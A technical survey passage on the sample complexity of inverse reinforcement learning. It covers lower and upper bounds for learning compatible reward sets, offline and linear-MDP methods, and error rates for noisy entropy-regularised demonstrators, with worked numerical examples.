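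All the useful samples come from action 2, which the agent never takes, so someone else has to try it. The lower bound is on the number of these trials. An observer who already knows the environment needs none, because the inequalities are then exact and a linear programme can find a suitable reward.

The lower bound therefore concerns the samples needed when the observer doesn't know the environment. It applies to a robot maker who has watched an expert but doesn't know what would have happened after other actions. It doesn't apply to a board game whose rules are public, however few games the observer has seen.

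Lower bounds on the number of demonstrations require an ensemble of problems across which the expert's behaviour changes. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) uses an ensemble whose problems differ in a reward parameter, with the expert's recorded actions as the data. Its lower bound on the probability of choosing the wrong parameter falls as the number of demonstrations grows.

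Metelli and colleagues also note that the 2021 result is about identifying one reward within a finite set, not about how accurately a learner can recover the whole compatible set. In the simplex ensemble, a learner succeeds by naming the worst state, even without knowing how large the shift $h$ is or which states lose probability to it.

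## The cost of learning every compatible reward

Komanduru and Honorio bound the number of samples needed to find one suitable reward. An observer who doesn't yet know how the reward will be used can instead estimate the whole compatible set and leave the choice to the user. To do this, the observer estimates the transitions and puts the estimates into the explicit formula for compatible rewards.

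Metelli and colleagues (2023) work out how many samples it takes to learn every compatible reward in undiscounted problems with a fixed number of steps, $H$. The reward lies between $-1$ and 1 and may depend on the state, the action and the step.

### The distance between two sets of rewards

To say how good an estimated set is, we need a distance between sets. Take the distance between two rewards to be the largest difference in any entry, written $\lVert R-R'\rVert_\infty$. The Hausdorff distance between sets $A$ and $B$ is then

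$$\mathcal H(A,B)=\max\left\{\max_{R\in A}\min_{R'\in B}\lVert R-R'\rVert_\infty,\;\; \max_{R'\in B}\min_{R\in A}\lVert R-R'\rVert_\infty\right\}.$$

In words, find the reward in either set that is farthest from the other set, and measure how far away it is. In the two-state example with state-only rewards between $-1$ and 1, the true set is $R(1)\ge R(2)$. Three possible estimates compare with it as follows:

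| Estimated set | Farthest true reward from the estimate | Farthest estimated reward from the truth | Hausdorff distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the zero reward | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Every reward | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $R(1)\ge R(2)+0.2$ | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

The first row shows why the definition measures distance in both directions. Zero is a compatible reward, so an observer who reports only zero says nothing false but misses every other compatible reward. Any two compatible sets are at most 1 apart, because both contain zero and no reward entry exceeds 1 in absolute value.

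Metelli and colleagues require an algorithm to return a set of rewards within $\varepsilon$ of the true set with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every environment and policy.

### Close environments have close compatible sets

This requirement is achievable only if a small error in the transitions moves the compatible set a small distance. Suppose the observer knows the policy, and let

$$\rho=\max_{s,a,t}\;(H-t+1)\sum_{s'}\big|P_t(s'|s,a)-\hat P_t(s'|s,a)\big|,$$

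where $t$ is the step and the hat marks an estimate. Metelli and colleagues prove that the Hausdorff distance between the true and estimated sets is at most $2\rho/(1+\rho)$. With 12 steps and a total error of 0.01 in each row of probabilities, $\rho$ is at most 0.12 and the sets are at most 0.21 apart.

The proof maps each reward in one set to a reward in the other. For a compatible reward $R$ with values $V$ and penalties $\zeta$, putting the same $V$ and $\zeta$ into the formula with the estimated transitions gives a reward that is compatible with the policy in the estimated environment. The two rewards differ only in the expected value of the next state, which changes by at most $\rho$ because no value exceeds the number of steps left.

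The new reward may have entries outside $[-1,1]$, so the last step is to divide it by $1+\rho$. The scaled reward is still compatible, has every entry in that range, and is within $2\rho/(1+\rho)$ of $R$. The same argument works in the other direction.

The theorem requires that the bounds be the only constraint on rewards. Restricting rewards to functions of the state, or requiring a fixed margin, reintroduces the abrupt changes described earlier.

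If the observer also has to estimate the policy, $\rho$ gains an extra term for each action where the observer is wrong about whether the agent ever uses it. How often the agent uses the action doesn't matter. One such mistake makes $\rho$ at least 1, at which point the theorem gives no guarantee.

### One biased action among many

The lower bound combines two families of hard problems. In both, the observer knows that the agent always takes action 1, so the samples are again trials of the environment rather than demonstrations.

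In the first family, every action in a state leads with equal probability to one of two permanent states, $s_+$ and $s_-$, with one possible exception. In one state, at one step, one action may lead to $s_+$ with probability $\tfrac12+\kappa$. The observer has to find out whether such an action exists.

The exception changes which rewards are compatible. Let $L$ be the number of steps left after the choice. Suppose $s_-$ gives a reward of 1 per step and $s_+$ gives $-1$. Suppose also that the biased action gives an immediate reward of 1 and action 1 gives $1-2\kappa L$. The biased action's immediate advantage of $2\kappa L$ exactly offsets its lower future reward, so action 1 is optimal.

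Without the bias, both actions have the same future, so action 1 is optimal only if its immediate reward is at least as large as the other action's. The nearest compatible reward gives both actions $1-\kappa L$, which changes two entries by $\kappa L$. The two compatible sets are therefore at least $\kappa L$ apart. If $\kappa L\ge2\varepsilon$, no estimate is less than $\varepsilon$ from both, so an accurate observer must in effect tell a fair coin from a biased one.

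A standard result, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, limits how well anyone can do this. If the data from the two problems have Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, then $\delta\ge\tfrac14e^{-D}$. Each trial of the suspect action contributes about $2\kappa^2$ to $D$, so the observer needs about

$$\frac{1}{2\kappa^2}\log\frac{1}{4\delta}$$

trials of it. Since $\kappa$ is of order $\varepsilon/H$, this is of order $H^2\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$.

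When no action is biased, the observer has to rule out a bias at every combination of state, action and step. There are on the order of $nkH$ combinations, and a trial of one gives no information about the others. Each needs on the order of $H^2\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ trials, so the total is of order $H^3nk\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$.

### Exponentially many transition rows

The second family gives each alternative action many possible next states. Action 1 leads to one of $N$ permanent states with equal probability, where $N$ is about half of $n$. Any other action leads to the $j$th of them with probability

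$$\frac{1+\kappa v_j}{N},$$

where half the entries of the vector $v$ are 1 and the rest are $-1$.

As before, some reward distinguishes the possibilities. Let the $j$th state give a reward of $-v_j$ per step, the alternative action give an immediate reward of 1, and action 1 give $1-\kappa L$. If the true vector is $v$, the alternative leads more often to states with reward $-1$, which lowers its return by $\kappa L$ on average, so the two actions are equally good. If the true vector is instead $w$, the alternative's return falls by less than $\kappa L$, so it is better than action 1. The reward is then incompatible, and correcting it requires a change proportional to $\kappa L$, provided that $v$ and $w$ differ in a fixed share of their entries.

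A packing argument gives at least $2^{N/5}$ such vectors, any two of which differ in at least a fixed fraction of their entries. By Fano's inequality, telling these vectors apart requires information on the order of the logarithm of their number, which is of order $N$, while each trial provides only about $\kappa^2/2$ nats. The observer therefore needs on the order of $n/\kappa^2$ trials, or $nH^2/\varepsilon^2$, for each state, action and step, and $H^3n^2k/\varepsilon^2$ in total.

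The 2021 bound used $n$ hypotheses, which contribute only $\log n$. With 1,000 states, the packing has about $10^{30}$ vectors for each row of transition probabilities, so the logarithm is 69 instead of 6.9. The observer also can't pool trials from different states, as in the 2021 problems, because every row has its own vector. The smaller 2021 bound still applies to the easier task of finding one good reward.

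Combining the two families, Metelli and colleagues state that the expected number of samples $m$ on some problem satisfies

$$\mathbb E[m]\ge\frac{1}{1024}\,\frac{H^3nk}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\frac12\log\frac1\delta+\frac n5\right).$$

If the transitions are the same at every step, the observer can pool samples across steps, and $H^3$ becomes $H^2$.

### A case with ten states

For $n=10$, $k=4$, $H=12$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=1/32$, $H^3nk/\varepsilon^2$ is 6.9 million, and dividing by 1,024 gives 6,750. The bracketed factor is $1.73+2=3.73$, so the bound is about 25,000 samples. Halving $\varepsilon$ would quadruple the bound.

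The printed proof doesn't quite support this figure. The theorem covers problems with at least 9 states and 12 steps, but the appendix proves the part that grows with $n$ only for at least 16 states and 131 steps. Even for larger problems, the theorem adds the bounds from the two families, but the proof justifies only the larger bound, which may be as little as half the sum.

The figure still holds, because calculating directly from the first family alone gives a larger number. Four of the ten states are the start, a branching point and the two outcomes, which leaves six where the choice can arise. Each of these has three alternative actions and six possible steps, so the biased action could be in any of 108 places. At least four steps remain after each choice, so a bias of $\kappa=0.05$ separates the sets by the required 0.2. Each place then needs $\log 8/0.00503\approx414$ trials, or about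 44,700 across all 108. The printed constant is smaller mainly because the proof overestimates the information in each trial by a factor of four.

### Sampling everything equally

A very simple algorithm matches the bound up to logarithmic factors. In each round, it takes one sample of every action in every state at every step. After $m$ rounds, it stops if

$$2H\sqrt{\frac{2}{m}\left[\log\frac{nkH}{\delta}+(n-1)\log\Big(e+\frac{em}{n-1}\Big)\right]}\;\le\;\varepsilon,$$

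and returns the compatible set for the estimated transitions. The left-hand side bounds the Hausdorff distance with probability at least $1-\delta$. It comes from the continuity theorem and a bound on how far observed frequencies can be from the true probabilities.

The $n-1$ inside the bracket comes from learning every compatible reward at once. For a single value function chosen in advance, errors in the estimated transitions partly cancel when we average over next states, and the error in the average shrinks like $H/\sqrt m$ regardless of the number of states. But the compatible set contains rewards for every value function, including the one that is largest at the states whose probabilities the observer happened to overestimate. The errors don't cancel for that value function, so the error in its average is of order $H\sqrt{n/m}$.

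Earlier guarantees avoided this factor by measuring error against a reference pair of rewards, one from each set. The uniform-sampling algorithm comes from that earlier work, and Metelli and colleagues re-analysed it for the stricter standard.

Bounds that match up to logarithmic factors can still be far apart at realistic problem sizes. In the ten-state case, the algorithm needs about 7.2 billion samples for its guarantee to hold, nearly 300,000 times the lower bound of 25,000. Constants account for a factor of about 8,000 and logarithms for a factor of 35. The theory is therefore much better at describing how the number of samples grows than at predicting how many a particular problem needs.

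### What the guarantee gives a user

A small Hausdorff distance means that the estimated set contains a reward close to the true one. If the user plans with that reward in the original environment, the resulting policy loses at most $2H\varepsilon$. In the ten-state case this bound is 2.4, and returns can range from $-12$ to 12. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 would need $\varepsilon=1/240$ and 576 times as many samples.

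However, the user doesn't know which reward in the set is the close one, and the set still contains the zero reward. Metelli and colleagues leave open how accuracy for the whole set relates to the quality of a reward chosen by a particular rule, such as choosing the one with the largest margin.

They also note that the analysis is worst-case. It gives the same sample sizes whether the agent's best action is clearly better than the others or nearly tied with them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the gaps between action values measure how easy a problem is, but these gaps can't be computed without a reward, and there is no agreed replacement.

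The distance is also demanding because it gives every state equal weight, even a state that no policy can reach. An observer with a simulator can sample such a state at will, but one who can only run the process from its start may never see it, so trajectories alone are not enough to meet this standard.

### Learning from recorded data

Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, therefore weight errors by how often a chosen evaluation policy visits each state. They build a true and an estimated reward from the same $V$ and $\zeta$, then take the largest difference between the evaluation policy's values under the two rewards, over all $V$ and $\zeta$. This measure still requires learning every compatible reward, but it ignores errors in states that the evaluation policy never visits.

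Their offline method uses a fixed record of trajectories, labelled with what the expert would do. It puts estimated transitions into the formula, then subtracts a penalty that is larger where data are scarce. With high probability, every estimated reward $\hat R$ is then at most the corresponding true reward $R$ in every entry.

This pessimism protects a planner from rewards that look good only because of sampling error. Write $J_\pi(R)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ under reward $R$. Suppose $\hat\pi$ is optimal for $\hat R$, and that the evaluation policy $\pi$ is optimal for $R$ and has values within $\varepsilon$ under the two rewards. Then

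$$J_{\hat\pi}(R)\ge J_{\hat\pi}(\hat R)\ge J_\pi(\hat R)\ge J_\pi(R)-\varepsilon,$$

so the planner loses at most $\varepsilon$. The first inequality fails if $\hat R$ can exceed $R$ somewhere that $\hat\pi$ goes.

The method needs at most order $H^4n^2C/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. The factor $C$ measures how poorly the record covers the evaluation policy. It is large if that policy often takes an action that is rare in the record, and infinite if the policy takes an action that never appears there. Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order $H^2nC\min(n,k)/\varepsilon^2$, which matches the upper bound in $n$, $C$ and $\varepsilon$ when there are at least as many actions as states.

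If the record consists only of the expert's trajectories and the expert is also the evaluation policy, on the order of $H^3n^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough. The result is then close to imitation, because actions missing from the record get the largest penalty and a planner will avoid them whether or not they are good.

Even seeing every state the expert visits can take many episodes. An argument in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* shows that $\log(n/\delta)/p$ episodes are enough to do so with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $n$ is the number of these states and $p$ is the probability that an episode includes the rarest one. With 10 states, $p=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, that is 530 episodes.

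### Scoring rewards instead of collecting them

All these bounds grow with the number of states $n$, so they are useless for a robot with a camera. Ordinary reinforcement learning methods often handle large state spaces by assuming structure. In a linear MDP, each state-action pair has $d$ known features, and both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in them. The number of samples needed to learn to act well then depends on $d$ and not on $n$.

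Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, prove that even with this structure, the number of questions the observer must ask the expert to learn the compatible set grows in proportion to $n$. This holds even if the expert is deterministic and the observer can ask what it would do in any state. The dependence on $n$ disappears if the observer already knows the expert's policy, so it comes from having to learn the expert's behaviour, not the environment.

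They propose to score rewards instead. The score of a reward $R$ is the amount the expert's policy $\pi$ would lose if $R$ were the true reward:

$$\text{score}(R)=\max_{\pi'}J_{\pi'}(R)-J_\pi(R).$$

A reward that makes the policy optimal from the start has a score of 0, and higher scores mean worse compatibility. In their example, an expert chooses once between a muffin, a cake and a bad soup, and takes the muffin:

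| Reward | Muffin | Cake | Soup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.99 | $-1$ | 0 |
| Cake slightly preferred | 0.99 | 1 | $-1$ | 0.01 |
| Soup preferred | $-1$ | $-1$ | 1 | 2 |
| Soup slightly preferred, cake hated | 0.99 | $-1$ | 1 | 0.01 |

The compatible set excludes the last three rewards, although the second is nearly right and the third is badly wrong. The score distinguishes the second from the third but not from the fourth, because an expert who always takes the muffin reveals nothing about how cake compares with soup.

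The ambiguity in rewards affects scores in other ways. The zero reward gets a perfect score, and dividing the third reward by 100 reduces its score from 2 to 0.02 without changing which behaviour is optimal. Scores are therefore comparable only between rewards of similar scale.

A user sets a threshold, and the algorithm accepts the rewards whose estimated scores fall below it. If the threshold is 0.05 and the estimates are accurate to within 0.02, the algorithm accepts every reward with a true score below 0.03 and rejects every one above 0.07, but it may misjudge those in between.

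The algorithm, CATY-IRL, estimates the two terms of the score separately, using the demonstrations for the expert's return and exploration of the environment for the highest possible return. It explores before it is given any candidate reward, and can then score candidates one at a time. In a linear MDP, order $H^3d\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ demonstrations and $H^5d(d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ episodes of exploration are enough, again ignoring other logarithms, and neither number depends on $n$.

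Lazzati and colleagues did not test the algorithm empirically, and they acknowledge that linear MDPs are too restrictive for many real applications.

### Is it harder than ordinary reinforcement learning?

Without linear structure, scoring costs as much as learning the set. Lazzati and colleagues prove that being ready to score any reward takes order

$$\frac{H^3nk}{\varepsilon^2}\left(n+\log\frac1\delta\right)$$

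episodes of exploration, and that CATY-IRL achieves this up to logarithms. For a single candidate known in advance, the $n$ in the bracket disappears. With 100 states and $\delta=0.01$, the bracket falls from about 105 to 4.6.

They prove the same lower bound for reward-free exploration, a form of ordinary reinforcement learning in which the learner explores first and finds out the reward afterwards. An existing algorithm matches this bound. The inverse problem therefore needs no more exploration than preparing for an unknown reward, but both can require up to $n$ times as much as learning to act for one known reward. Zhao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for recorded data, calling IRL "not much harder than standard RL" in a certain sense. Their rate resembles the one for ordinary offline learning, apart from a factor of up to $n$ for covering every value function.

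Later work has extended both approaches to offline data. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) adapts the scores to suboptimal experts and offline data, but only for finite problems without linear structure, because the usual measures of coverage in linear MDPs don't fit its definition. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* offers an offline algorithm with function approximation. Its guarantee covers one direction of the Hausdorff distance: as the optimal policy's worst-case loss over the learned set goes to zero, every reward in that set approaches one compatible with the optimal policy.

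### Continuous states and actions

When states and actions are both continuous, the compatible set has infinitely many dimensions and infinitely many constraints. Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, relax the constraints by a small $\varepsilon$. They show that a reward satisfies the relaxed constraints exactly when the expert's policy falls short of optimal by at most $\varepsilon(2-\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$ under it. The relaxed set therefore consists of the rewards whose score, now with discounting, is at most this bound, which is $11\varepsilon$ at $\gamma=0.9$.

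To pick a useful reward from the compatible set, the method requires the penalties $\zeta$ to integrate to 1 over all states and actions. This excludes constant rewards if the agent could start in any state, because all their penalties are zero.

A computer can't check a constraint at every point, so Kamoutsi and colleagues write the reward and the value function as weighted sums of basis functions and impose the constraints only at randomly drawn state-action pairs. The number of pairs needed grows like $(1/\varepsilon)^D$, where $D$ is the combined dimension of states and actions. For a machine with four state variables and two controls, making $\varepsilon$ ten times smaller takes a million times as many pairs. The observer needs this many even when the environment and the policy are known exactly. Drawing more of the pairs from places the expert visits might reduce the number, but Kamoutsi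 and colleagues leave that to future work.

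## Error rates when demonstrators are noisy

An error rate should be stated for a quantity that the data can determine. A noisy demonstrator's policy determines the reward only up to shaping, so the distance between an estimate and the true reward is a poor measure of accuracy. For example, the two-state agent with $\lambda=0.5$ behaves identically whether it gets 1 for being in state 1 or 0.5 for taking action 1. These rewards differ by 1 when the agent takes action 2 in state 1, and observing the agent for longer never reduces that difference.

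One option is to measure the distance between two classes of equivalent rewards, defined as the smallest distance between a member of one and a member of the other. Another is to pick one member of each class by a fixed rule and estimate that member. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) takes the second approach. It shows that shaping leaves the likelihood of the data unchanged, so maximum likelihood has a flat surface of solutions, and it uses a normalisation to select one.

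The two options agree if the rule picks the member with the smallest mean square and we measure distance by the mean square difference. The classes are parallel because the same shaping terms generate all of them. The smallest member of each class is where the perpendicular from the origin meets it, so the distance between two classes equals the distance between their smallest members.

### Which rewards are equivalent over a fixed number of steps

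*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* studies demonstrators who make $H$ decisions without discounting. The observer knows the environment and $\lambda$, and has $m$ independent trajectories. States and actions may be continuous, and the reward may change at each step. Two rewards then produce the same distribution of trajectories exactly when they differ by a shaping term plus changes on events that never occur. The shaping term at step $t$ is

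$$\psi_t(s)-\sum_{s'}P_t(s'|s,a)\,\psi_{t+1}(s'),$$

where $\psi$ is zero after the last step (with continuous states, an integral replaces the sum).

The set of impossible events depends only on the environment and the starting state, not on the unknown reward, because a noisy agent can take any action under any reward. This makes the classes easier to work with. With continuous states, a single position may have probability zero, and changing the reward there has no effect on behaviour.

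To get error rates, the paper assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, $R_t(s,a)=\theta\cdot\phi_t(s,a)$, with bounded weights and features. Some changes to the weights may still leave behaviour unchanged. For example, changing the weight on a feature that always equals 1 only adds a constant to the reward. The main theorem assumes that there are no such changes, but the proof also works after projecting them out, which amounts to measuring error between classes of weights that produce the same behaviour.

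### Matching what the demonstrators collect

Let $J(\theta)$ be the highest expected total of rewards and entropy bonuses under the weights $\theta$, and let $\bar\phi$ be the demonstrators' average feature totals per trajectory. The estimator is

$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\;\big[J(\theta)-\theta\cdot\bar\phi\big].$$

The gradient of $J$ at $\theta$ is the vector of expected feature totals for an entropy-regularised agent with weights $\theta$. At the minimum, the fitted agent therefore collects the same totals on average as the demonstrators, unless the weights hit their bound.

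Maximum likelihood and the method based on feature totals give the same answer with unlimited data, and also with finite data if the transitions and the starting state are deterministic. Otherwise their answers can differ, because feature totals depend partly on where random transitions sent the demonstrators, whereas the likelihood depends only on how probable their choices were in the states they reached.

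Matching totals is easier to compute, though, because the problem is convex, so an optimiser can't get stuck at a poor local minimum. Maximising the likelihood has no such guarantee, because the negative log-likelihood isn't always convex. In one two-step example from the paper, it is 1.29 at one reward and 1.48 at another, but 1.64 halfway between them.

### Where the fast rate comes from

For example, if an agent chooses between action 1, with reward $\theta=1$, and action 2, with reward 0, and $\lambda=1$, it takes action 1 with probability 0.731. The estimator reduces to the log-odds of the observed frequency of action 1, so a frequency of 0.741 gives an estimate of 1.05. At this estimate, the loss $J(\theta)-\theta\cdot\phi$, computed with the true average instead of the observed one, is only 0.00026 above its minimum, because the loss is flat there. Halving the error in the frequency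 roughly halves the error in $\theta$ and quarters the excess loss.

Observed averages are off by an amount of order $1/\sqrt m$, so the excess loss is of order $1/m$. Earlier analyses guaranteed only $1/\sqrt m$ for the excess loss.

The general theorem measures error with a matrix $W$, the second derivatives of $J$ at the best-fitting weights $\theta_*$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$(\hat\theta-\theta_*)^\top W(\hat\theta-\theta_*)\;\lesssim\;\frac{d_*\log(1/\delta)}{m},$$

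plus a term of order $1/m^2$. The quantity $d_*$ is an effective number of parameters. It equals $\lambda d$ if the environment is deterministic and the demonstrators really are optimal, in the entropy-regularised sense, for some reward of the assumed form. Random transitions can make it larger, because they add luck to the feature totals. The theorem also covers demonstrators who don't fit any reward of this form, in which case the estimate approaches the best-fitting one. It does not require them to visit every state.

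The main technical step is to show that the curvature of $J$ changes by at most a factor of $e$ within some distance of $\theta_*$. The argument from the single choice then applies in this region, so the observer needs enough trajectories for the estimate to fall inside it. The observer needs more trajectories when $\lambda$ or the smallest curvature is small.

"Fast" describes the rate for the squared error. Estimating the weights to within $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories, which is the usual statistical rate. A guarantee of $1/\sqrt m$ on the loss would only show that on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ trajectories are enough.

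The matrix $W$ also hides how hard it is to learn from an agent that rarely makes mistakes. For the single choice, $W=p(1-p)/\lambda$, where $p$ is the probability of action 1, so the standard error of $\hat\theta$ is about

$$\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\,m}}.$$

Reducing this to 0.1 takes about 510 choices at $\lambda=1$ and 230 at $\lambda=0.42$, the most informative noise level for this reward. At $\lambda=0.1$ it takes about 22,000, which is roughly the number of choices the observer must see to observe one mistake. The theorem's weighted error is of order $\lambda/m$ in all three cases.

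*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also proves a lower bound. For large enough $m$, every estimator has a weighted squared error of at least $c\lambda d/m$ with probability at least one half, for some true reward arbitrarily close to any chosen one. The proof applies Fano's inequality to at least $8^d$ nearby weight vectors. Only the demonstrators' behaviour differs between them, so the bound applies to the number of demonstrations. It matches the upper bound, up to logarithmic factors, only when the environment is deterministic and the reward has the assumed form. The constant $c$ in the proof is about 0.00014, so the bound is informative about the rate but of little use for estimating how many trajectories a particular problem needs.

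In environments with random transitions, maximum likelihood ignores the randomness and should need fewer trajectories, but its loss may not be convex. Whether any method is both statistically optimal and practical to compute is still an open question.

The main theorem also bounds the divergence between the demonstrators' trajectories and the fitted agent's, and this bound is of order $d/m$ in the favourable case. Copying the policy directly achieves the same rate when the logarithm of the policy has a similarly simple form with $d$ features. Inferring a reward does better when the reward is simple but the policy is complicated.

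### The least-squares reward

*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* fixes one member of each class instead. It returns to discounted problems without a deadline, and the data are one long record of $m$ steps. As the formula for a single noisy policy shows, every compatible reward is $\lambda\log\pi(a|s)$ plus a shaping term. The paper selects the one with the smallest mean square, where each state-action pair counts in proportion to how often the expert visits it in the long run:

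$$R_{\mathrm{LS}}=\lambda\log\pi+v_*-\gamma Pv_*,\qquad v_*=\arg\min_v\;\mathbb{E}\big[(\lambda\log\pi+v-\gamma Pv)^2\big].$$

Here $Pv$ is the expected value of $v$ at the next state. The minimum is unique because $\gamma$ is below 1.

For the two-state agent with $\lambda=0.5$ and true reward $(1,0)$, the least-squares reward is 0.2 for being in state 1 plus 0.4 for taking action 1, minus a constant of about 0.44. This puts action 1 ahead by the correct amount, $0.4+0.5\times0.2=0.5$. Least squares splits the credit between the state and the action because that keeps the reward small, and the constant makes the expert's average reward zero.

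The estimation has two steps:

1. Fit the policy by maximum likelihood, with an optional penalty for complexity. Every candidate policy must give each action a probability of at least $\alpha$.
2. Take $\lambda$ times the logarithm of the fitted policy and add the shaping term that makes the mean square smallest.

The second step is a projection, which never enlarges an error, so the error in the reward is at most the error in $\lambda\log\hat\pi$. The discount factor doesn't appear in this bound. The bound relies on knowing the transitions and the expert's long-run visit frequencies exactly.

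### Why rare actions are costly

The reward depends on the logarithm of each action's probability, so a small error in a probability $p$ changes $\lambda\log p$ by about $\lambda$ times the relative error in $p$. After $N$ visits to a state, the relative error is typically $\sqrt{(1-p)/(pN)}$.

Suppose the observer sees 10,000 visits to a state. For an action with probability 0.5, the relative error is 1%, so the reward is off by about $0.01\lambda$. An action with probability 0.001 occurs about 10 times, give or take 3, and the error is about $0.32\lambda$. Reducing it to $0.01\lambda$ would take about 10 million visits. An action with probability 0.0001 has a 37% chance of never occurring, in which case its estimated log-probability is minus infinity. The floor $\alpha$ prevents this, but it biases the estimate if the true probability is below $\alpha$.

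The paper's bound on the mean squared error is much less sensitive to rare actions than this calculation suggests. Leaving out constants and minor terms, it is

$$\lambda^2L\left[\Delta+\frac{\tau L}{m}\Big(D\log\frac{m}{\alpha}+\log\frac1\delta\Big)\right],\qquad L=\log\frac1\alpha+2.$$

Here $D$ measures the complexity of the candidate policies, and $\Delta$ is the error of the best one, including any penalty. The mixing time $\tau$ is the number of steps after which the record depends little on where it started, so $m$ steps provide about as much information as $m/\tau$ independent observations. Lowering the floor from one in a thousand to one in a million raises $L$ only from 8.9 to 15.8.

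The bound averages squared error over the expert's own choices. An action with probability $p$ has a squared error of about $\lambda^2/(pN)$ but a weight of only $p$, so it contributes about $\lambda^2/N$ however rare it is. A planner doesn't use these weights. If the environment changes so that a formerly rare action leads somewhere valuable, the full error in that action's reward affects the plan.

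### States, actions and the discount factor

If the policy is a table of probabilities, $D$ is roughly $n(k-1)$, and the squared error is of order $\lambda^2nk\tau/m$, ignoring logarithms. For continuous states with $D_s$ coordinates, the paper assumes that the action values are smooth, with smoothness $b$ (roughly the number of derivatives they have), and fits the policy with neural networks. The squared error is then of order

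$$\left(\frac{\lambda^2k\tau}{m}\right)^{2b/(D_s+2b)},$$

again ignoring logarithms. Doubling the number of actions can be offset by doubling the data, but additional state variables are much more expensive. With $b=1$, halving the error takes 16 times as much data for two state variables and 256 times as much for six.

A lower bound has the same exponent and dependence on $\lambda$ and $k$. However, it applies to rewards whose shaping term is fixed and known. The shaping term of the least-squares reward depends on the unknown policy, so the bound doesn't quite prove that the two-step method is optimal for its own target.

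The proof of the upper bound treats $\lambda$ as fixed, and the smallest action probabilities can fall exponentially as $\lambda$ shrinks. The factor $\lambda^2$ therefore does not show that nearly perfect experts are the easiest to learn from.

The error bound depends on the discount factor again when the observer doesn't know the transitions. The paper then approximates them with a finite set of basis functions and computes the projection from a second, independent record. One term in the bound is the policy error multiplied by $(1-\gamma)^{-4}$, which is 10,000 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 100 million at $\gamma=0.99$. This is only an upper bound, so the actual error may be much smaller.

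### Comparison with exactly optimal demonstrators

These results look much better than the bounds for exactly optimal demonstrators, but they count different samples and have different targets. The table gives the order of the number of samples needed for an error of $\varepsilon$, ignoring logarithms of other quantities. The row for Metelli and colleagues gives their 2023 result on learning every compatible reward.

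| Result | What a sample is | Assumed known | Target and error measure | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metelli and colleagues | A trial of the environment | The expert's policy | Every compatible reward; largest error in any entry | $H^3nk(n+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ |
| *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | An expert trajectory | Transitions and $\lambda$ | $d$ weights, up to shaping; error weighted by $W$ | $\lambda d\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ in the favourable case |
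| *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* | A step of an expert's record | Transitions, visit frequencies, $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ | The least-squares reward; average over the expert's choices | $\lambda^2nk\tau/\varepsilon^2$ for a table of probabilities |

All three grow like $1/\varepsilon^2$, so noise doesn't make the rate faster, but it does change what the observer has to learn from the demonstrations. If an expert is known to be deterministic, one visit to a state reveals its choice there, and most of the effort goes into learning where the other actions lead. A noisy expert's action frequencies take many visits to estimate, but they also determine the penalties that an optimal expert leaves undetermined.

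Neither kind of bound guarantees transfer. With unlimited data, the two-step method recovers the least-squares reward for the two-state agent exactly. Under that reward, the predicted probability of action 1 after the rewiring is 0.65, but the agent takes it with probability 0.27. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* suggests extending this kind of statistical analysis to several experts or environments, where the data could replace much of the normalisation.
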